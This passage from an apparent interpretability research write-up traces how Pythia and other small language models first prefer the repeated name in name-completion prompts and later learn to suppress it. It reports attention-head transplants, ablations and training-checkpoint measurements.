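The value of $I$ was negative at every floor, from −0.335 in the 1B model to −1.250 in the retrained 160M model. Two mentions together therefore added less than the sum of their separate effects, whereas an extra boost from a match would have made them add more.

Copying in proportion to the number of mentions would make $I$ about zero. The negative value means that the second mention adds less than proportional copying would, though it still adds something. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with a third name, the logit of "John" fell by 0.68, the logit of "Mary" rose by 0.15, and accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. At the floor, "John" seems to get the higher logit because the heads can copy it from two places, not because the model favors a name for being repeated.

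#### Copying heads, name movers and induction heads

These copying heads appear at about the same time as the heads that later solve the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of heads through Pythia's training. Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 950 to 3,800. All three official models reach their floor within this range.

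Head 4.6 of Pythia 160M, for example, started to copy names after about 4 billion tokens, near step 1,900, and stopped at about 30 billion, near step 14,000. It is in the frozen set and among the five heads that write most strongly towards the repeated name at the floor. So at least one of the copying heads is a newly developed name mover.

Induction heads emerge at almost the same time as the preference for the repeated name. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that they appear at around step 1,000 in all the Pythia models it examined. The timing alone can't distinguish name copying from induction, but the prompts use the standard construction, in which strict induction at the final "to" has no name to copy.

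### Suppression arrives later

During recovery, another head begins to lower the logit of "John". Dahiya and Blondin found it by replacing each head in the finished model with its average output and choosing the one whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary". In Pythia 160M this is head 8.9 (L8H9 in their notation). They then followed that head back through the earlier checkpoints.

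| Training step | Attention from END to S2 | Direct effect on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The last column shows how far the head's output points along the direction that raises the logit of "John", so a negative number means the head lowers that logit. At the floor, head 8.9 hardly attends to the second "John" and hardly affects the logit of "John". One thousand steps later, it places most of its attention on that token.

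The equivalent heads in the larger models follow the same broad pattern. In the 410M model, attention to S2 rises from 6% to 72% within 1,000 steps of the floor, then later falls to 34%. In the 1B model, it rises from 1% at the floor to 53% after training. The checkpoints, at 1,000 steps, are too far apart to show whether the suppression starts before the preference recovers or at the same time.

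#### Moving the mature head into the early model

To test whether the head caused the recovery or only developed during it, the researchers copied the head's final weights into the same head at the floor and left all other weights unchanged. The early model then computed the head's attention and output from its own residual stream.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | With the mature head | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy with the mature head |
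|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Copying in one mature head was enough to turn a preference for "John" into one for "Mary" at all three model sizes. Copying in eight randomly chosen mature heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap between the floor and the finished model, and in the 160M model it made the preference slightly worse.

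When the researchers multiplied the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model, the logit difference rose only to −0.535, so the early head isn't just a weaker version of the finished one. But the transplanted head works with the early model's own activations, so by the floor these must already contain enough information to find the repeated name. The model lacks a head that uses this information to lower that name's logit.

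Suppressing "John" accounts for only part of the recovery, because the finished model is also better at producing "Mary". In the 410M model, when the researchers added the mature weights of eight heads that write the correct name, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9% to 88.1%.

### Training runs of GPT-2 and OLMo

OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2 small, so nobody outside the company can check whether it went through the same period. Stanford researchers trained other models with the same architecture and released their checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin tested two of these runs at step 1,500 and found logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741, or odds of 4.4 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 for the repeated name. The preference is about twice as large as in Pythia 160M.

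One experiment replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a matched prompt that has a third name in place of the second "John". This helped "Mary" early in training and badly hurt it later.

| Change in logit difference | First run, step 1,500 | First run, after training | Second run, step 1,500 | Second run, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP replaced | +1.123 | −4.081 | +1.472 | −4.607 |
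| Mature suppressing head replaced | −0.002 | −1.928 | −0.002 | −1.506 |

The suppressing head is 10.10 in the first run and 10.7 in the second. Head 10.7 is also a negative name mover in OpenAI's model, but this is a coincidence, because the same head doesn't have the same role in separately trained models. In both runs, as in Pythia, information about the repeated name already favours "John" before the suppressing head has any measurable effect.

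The match is limited to that. The researchers didn't identify copying heads in the GPT-2 runs or swap the name that any head reads. Replacing a whole MLP output removes information about both repetition and which name is at S2, so this method can't show how "John" reaches the prediction.

The evidence from OLMo-1B, a model from a third family, is weaker still. After about 4 billion training tokens, its accuracy was 43.7% and its logit difference was −0.220. Replacing the state at S2 raised the difference by only 0.045, about a fifth of the preference for the repeated name. The researchers didn't identify copying heads in this model either.

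The dip is common across Pythia's sizes. Accuracy falls to 29.7% in the 2.8B model, 32.3% in the 6.9B model and 42.0% in the 12B model. The smallest model, Pythia 70M, has the strongest preference for "John". Its logit difference reaches −2.327, which is odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of "John". According to Tigges and colleagues, this model never learns the task.

### Why copying might come first

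Dahiya and Blondin leave open why models learn to copy "John" before they learn to suppress it. One possibility is that suppression does not help until another part of the model has made "John" a likely answer. Another is that copying improves predictions of ordinary text much more often than avoiding a repeated name does.

They tested the second idea with a tiny artificial task. Most training examples had three different symbols, and the right answer was the last one. In 2–10% of examples, the third symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models trained on this mixture fell below chance accuracy on the rare examples for part of training. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce a dip. However, "copying" here means only predicting the last symbol, and the result doesn't show which heads do it.

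A more realistic experiment mixed name-completion sentences into Wikipedia text and tested the models on unseen names. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy fell to about 46% and then rose to about 90%. When they made up 30%, accuracy didn't fall below its starting value.

The model with no added sentences never learned the task, and at the end of training it still preferred the repeated name on about 72% of the prompts with unseen names. This result is the most relevant to whether the preference is a default, because it shows that the preference can last in a model that never learns to override it.

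The preference was weaker in two small models trained only on ordinary web text. Their accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout training, and their logit differences fell to about −0.26 before ending at +0.141 and −0.231.

Early models may also be more generally prone to giving a competing answer. In a test of factual recall, the prompt states the capitals of two countries, and the model must then give the first one again. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000 before it recovered to 91.7%. Each capital appears only once in the prompt, so repetition can't explain this dip, but the wrong capital is more recent. Recency may therefore also contribute to the dip on names, although the swap at S1 shows that it isn't the only cause.

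### Whether the early preference survives in finished models

Removing the suppressing head from finished Pythia models weakens their preference for "Mary" but does not reverse it. If the models still preferred "John" beneath the suppression, removing the head should bring that preference back. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced head 8.9 in the 160M model, the logit difference fell from 3.790 to 1.131, and the model still preferred "Mary" on 77.7% of prompts. After the equivalent replacements, the logit difference was 1.337 in the 410M model and 1.634 in the 1B model, and they preferred "Mary" on 90.0% and 99.3% of prompts, respectively.

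This is a weaker test than removing the S-inhibition heads from GPT-2 small. Those heads steer the name movers' attention, whereas head 8.9 lowers the logit of "John" directly, which is closer to copy suppression. Copy suppression works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that it helps in Pythia, where both names are already likely when the copy-suppression heads run and the heads lower the logit of the one that occurs more often.

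Pythia also has S-inhibition heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 in the finished 160M model, and Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's name movers use the signal from such heads to attend to the right name. Replacing only head 8.9 leaves that signal in place. The remaining 1.131 therefore shows that this suppressor isn't the only thing keeping the finished model from preferring "John", but it can't show what the model would do without any S-inhibition signal.

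Dahiya and Blondin replaced a group of 14 suppressing heads in the official 160M model, which reduced the correct name's lead. They plot only the change in that lead, so the result doesn't show whether the model then preferred "John".

#### What remains without the state at S2

Disrupting the state at the second "John" is a broader test, because both the S-inhibition heads and the direct suppressors depend on that state. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, this left a logit difference of −0.33. The values for the other models are the original logit difference plus the reported change, which assumes that both come from the same prompts.

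| Finished model | What the researchers replaced | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | State at S2 | 3.79 | −0.33 |
| OLMo-1B | State at S2 | 4.43 | −0.71 |
| GPT-2, first run | Output of the first MLP | 3.41 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2, second run | Output of the first MLP | 3.65 | −0.96 |

All four values are negative, with odds between 1.4 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 in favor of the repeated name. They are the best sign in these experiments of a remaining preference for "John" in finished models. The GPT-2 results are cleaner than the MLP knockouts in OpenAI's model. The matched prompts are identical up to the second "John", so replacing it can't affect how the model represents either name in the opening clause.

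The values are probably not the early preference coming back. In Pythia 160M, the same disruption at the floor removed the preference for "John" and left +0.20. The early preference depended on the state at S2, so it can't be the source of a preference that appears only when that state is gone. In OLMo, the remaining preference is more than three times as large as the early one, which is hard to explain if it is a remnant.

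The replacements could also leave misleading information in the model. In both the GPT-2 runs and the MLP knockouts, first-layer heads can still mark the second "John" as a repeat. In the GPT-2 runs, however, the replacement MLP output also represents another name, and this mixture might favour "John" by accident. The researchers do not report the probability of "John" after these replacements or separate results for the two name orders.

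#### What became of the copying heads

The heads that copied "John" at the floor didn't keep doing so. When Dahiya and Blondin applied the same control-mean replacement to the same frozen heads at later checkpoints, it helped "Mary" much less and no longer did so consistently. In a related test on the official 160M model, the group's effect eventually changed sign, so the heads helped the right answer.

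That change makes sense given what some of these heads later do. Five of the 21 frozen heads also appear in the circuit that Haklay and colleagues list for the finished 160M model. Heads 8.2 and 10.7 are name movers, 4.6 and 4.11 are induction heads, and 6.6 is an S-inhibition head. Merullo and colleagues also treat head 6.6 in Pythia as an inhibition head. Head 6.6 thus helped push the early model towards "John" and later became part of the mechanism that steers the finished model away from it.

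Such labels need some caution. Haklay and colleagues found that one head labelled a previous token head in earlier work attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases on ordinary text. But the change of sign doesn't depend on the labels, and it shows that training altered the contribution of the copying heads as well as adding suppression after them. Removing the suppression from a finished model would therefore not recreate the model at its floor.
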